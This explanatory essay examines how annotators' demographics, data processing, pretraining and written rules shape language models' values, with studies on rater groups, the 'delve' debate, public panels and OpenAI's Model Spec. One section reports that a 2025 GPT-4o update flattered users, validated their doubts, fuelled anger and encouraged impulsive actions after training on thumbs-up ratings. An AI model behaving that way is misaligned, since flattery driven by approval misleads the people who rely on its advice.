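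Nationality is a poor guide to values too. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. Some replies leaned towards religion and tradition, and others towards secular reasoning or personal freedom. A grieving user, for instance, might or might not want a reply to mention the support of their faith. People differed widely within every country, so a developer can't capture the range of values in Brazil by hiring a few Brazilians.

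### When the trained model changes too

Differences between raters affect users only if training passes them on to the model. Ali and colleagues tested whether it does by training copies of seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On average, copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. For emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

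These effects are statistically significant but small. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness. The researchers also found that how they processed the ratings could matter more than who gave them.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating, on the five-point scale | −0.242 |
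| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Every rating, reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| The majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Replacing every rating with the majority rating changed the result by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, so the unanimous set was small, and the amount of data may explain some of the results. But averaging keeps as many replies as majority voting, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, probably because one strong objection lowers an average but doesn't change a majority of three.

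Bhatia and colleagues studied which stage of training changes a model's stance. They asked models 550 questions on 11 subjects, based on prompts from PRISM, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They trained some models on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and others on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, whereas 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

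The models soon took on these tendencies. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training run. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These datasets were meant to teach models to converse and follow instructions, not to take a position on immigration. An earlier chatbot wrote the WildChat answers, so the new model probably also picked up some effects of that chatbot's rules and annotators.

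Preference comparisons then changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods they tried. But they have a good explanation for why the effect was usually small, which is that the two answers in a pair in the standard datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in style or length. An annotator who opposes immigration can't express that view when both answers defend immigration.

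To test this explanation, the researchers created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They marked the supportive answers as better in one version of the data and the opposing answers as better in the other. Training on the first version with direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, raised support on immigration by 53 points. The reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT didn't raise it at all, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more change. The same judgements can have a large effect or none, depending on how the developer trains on them.

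Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with the choice of answers. When they sampled four ordinary answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a single model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then tried to train models towards particular values, using GPT-4o in place of the annotators. Training on ordinary answers, including PRISM's original answers, hardly changed the models. When the answers were more varied, the trained models beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons.

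Meta used this method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different groups judged the same answers. Most expert datasets are private, and their buyers may not check whether the answers differed in the values they expressed. A panel of theologians would have little influence on a model if all four answers to the grieving user were secular.

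### What remains from pre-training

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They then had each model score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

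The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The researchers found the same difference in versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been through pre-training, so feedback from annotators after that stage could not have caused it.

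In experiments with another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma. Those based on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but many expert datasets are much smaller than 100,000 comparisons. Nvidia's specialists in science and mathematics, for example, supplied fewer than 5,000, which might leave most of a starting model's slant in place.

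### Did annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for using "delve" far more often than most people do. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that this came from annotators in African countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in business English. If so, the annotators' regional English reached users around the world through the model.

Human feedback may well have played a part. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the feedback process and found that participants tended to prefer texts containing certain words that models overuse. But annotators anywhere might like a word that sounds formal or thorough, and even a slight preference could have a large effect. If annotators preferred answers with "delve" 51% of the time, all else being equal, training to completion at the penalty strength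 OpenAI used for InstructGPT would multiply the odds of using the word by about seven.

The regional part of the claim is weaker. Scale's platform Remotasks had workers in Nigeria and Kenya until March 2024, but that doesn't show they judged ChatGPT's answers. InstructGPT's annotators mostly came from elsewhere, and OpenAI hasn't published comparable information about later models. A proper test would give Nigerian, Filipino and American annotators pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use "delve" or a synonym, then train a model on each group's choices. If only the model trained on the Nigerian annotators' choices used "delve" more often, that would support Hern's explanation.

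### When users' ratings rewarded flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

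The episode is good evidence that the people who supply feedback can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of users' ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the ratings' effect, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without them. The users also differed from hired annotators. They chose when to rate an answer, and many were judging answers about their own lives, which gave them more reason to enjoy flattery than an annotator reading about a stranger.

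Some of OpenAI's in-house testers reacted differently, saying the model felt slightly off. They were experts in OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, not in psychology, and most of their concerns were about tone. OpenAI released the update after small trials with users gave positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' reaction shows the value of having a second group of judges whom the model isn't flattering.

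*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The timing of feedback can matter as much as who gives it, because the same users might have given a lower rating a month later, after acting on the model's advice.

### What credentials do to the annotator pool

Selecting annotators for their credentials changes the makeup of the pool, though the published figures show only part of the change. The most direct effect is on education. Most of Scale's American contributors have a bachelor's degree, whereas most American adults don't. The effect on age depends on the credential. InstructGPT's annotators and the Outlier workers in the DiPLab study were mostly young, but GDPval's experts averaged 14 years of experience, so most must have been considerably older.

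Requiring a credential can also narrow the range of nationalities, as when a project requires an American medical licence, but HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries. InstructGPT's annotators were fairly evenly split between men and women. A similar figure for mathematicians or engineers would be useful, but vendors usually advertise their experts' degrees and employers, not their sex or politics. Vendors also say little about social class, and education and pay are poor substitutes for it, because a surgeon may come from a poor family. Meta paid the Community Alignment annotators $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, rates that reflect the price of their time more than their background.

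When selection makes annotators unrepresentative of the public, even a modest difference of opinion between groups can change which answer a model favours. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other people prefer a certain answer about immigration. If 40% of the public are graduates, 48% of the public prefer that answer, but in an annotator pool that is 80% graduates, a 56% majority prefer it. With a drift penalty of 0.1, and the same assumptions as in the example of the hundred psychiatrists, a model trained on the public's choices would give that answer about 31% of the time, and one trained on the pool's choices about 92% of the time. A developer that records who made each judgement can reduce this effect by giving non-graduates more weight.

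Professional training may also affect values, and weighting can't correct for that if everyone in the pool has the same profession. Lawyers may care more than others about liability, and doctors more about physical harm. But people with the same training can still have different outlooks, as the three psychiatrists' very different scores showed.

### Experts or a representative panel?

The best argument for using experts on moral and political questions is that they can foresee consequences most people would miss. A specialist in elections may know how a harmless-looking request for a persuasive message could become part of a campaign aimed at millions of voters. A moral philosopher may notice that a model's answers to two similar cases rely on contradictory principles. A representative panel still has a stronger claim than either expert to decide how much political persuasion a society should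 tolerate, because its members share the risks and benefits with everyone else.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, and asked each to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

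The 80% figure is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. That model had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI also chose the prompts. The panel was diverse, but participants had to read English, so it did not represent the world's population.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest because of its principles or practical difficulties. It had good reason not to adopt everything, since participants judged one conversation at a time and didn't have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. But because OpenAI chose which changes to adopt, the panel only advised it. Coyne thinks a representative group has real authority only if the company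 agrees to be bound by its verdicts, just as a government can set up an agency that makes decisions independently.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a dataset of what the same participants wanted from each answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to make a clear moral objection to discrimination in a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

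The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For the manager, it keeps a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women in leadership, and a ban on encouraging advertisements aimed only at men. It leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. A short list is easier to apply, but combining the criteria removed the most difficult moral choice.

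To test the criteria, the team had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, which suggests that such criteria describe a group much better than they describe its individual members.

A panel could do better with more time and expert advice. Specialists in election law could explain the likely effects of a rule about political messages, and panel members could question them and then vote, so the specialists wouldn't decide the trade-off on their own. This process would cost more and take longer than a survey, so a developer could use it for a few important rules but not for thousands of individual answers.

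### Do written rules make annotators less important?

A developer might argue that annotators' values hardly matter if it writes down how the model should behave. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses a written list of principles to judge whether answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's written rules as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read and criticize them, and a developer can change one sentence without recruiting new annotators.

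But the rules still need interpreting. Under one of OpenAI's examples, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. That could mean writing a one-sided essay for anyone who asks, or writing the essay and adding the other side's objections. OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends on which model interprets the rules. That model's own training may have included human preferences, so annotators can affect how a model applies the rules even when none of them judges the final answers.

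Other rewards in training can also lead a model to break its written rules. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI's models followed the rules much better than the company's best system had the previous May, but still had significant room to improve.

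Annotators have the least influence where a rule is precise and the developer checks that the model follows it. A rule against giving out a private person's home address leaves little to interpret. The Model Spec also asks models to be empathetic, which leaves more to interpret. Liberals and conservatives in Ali's study disagreed about which replies were emotionally aware. A developer can settle such disagreements by writing a more detailed rule, but then its own staff, another small and highly educated group, decide what counts as empathy.
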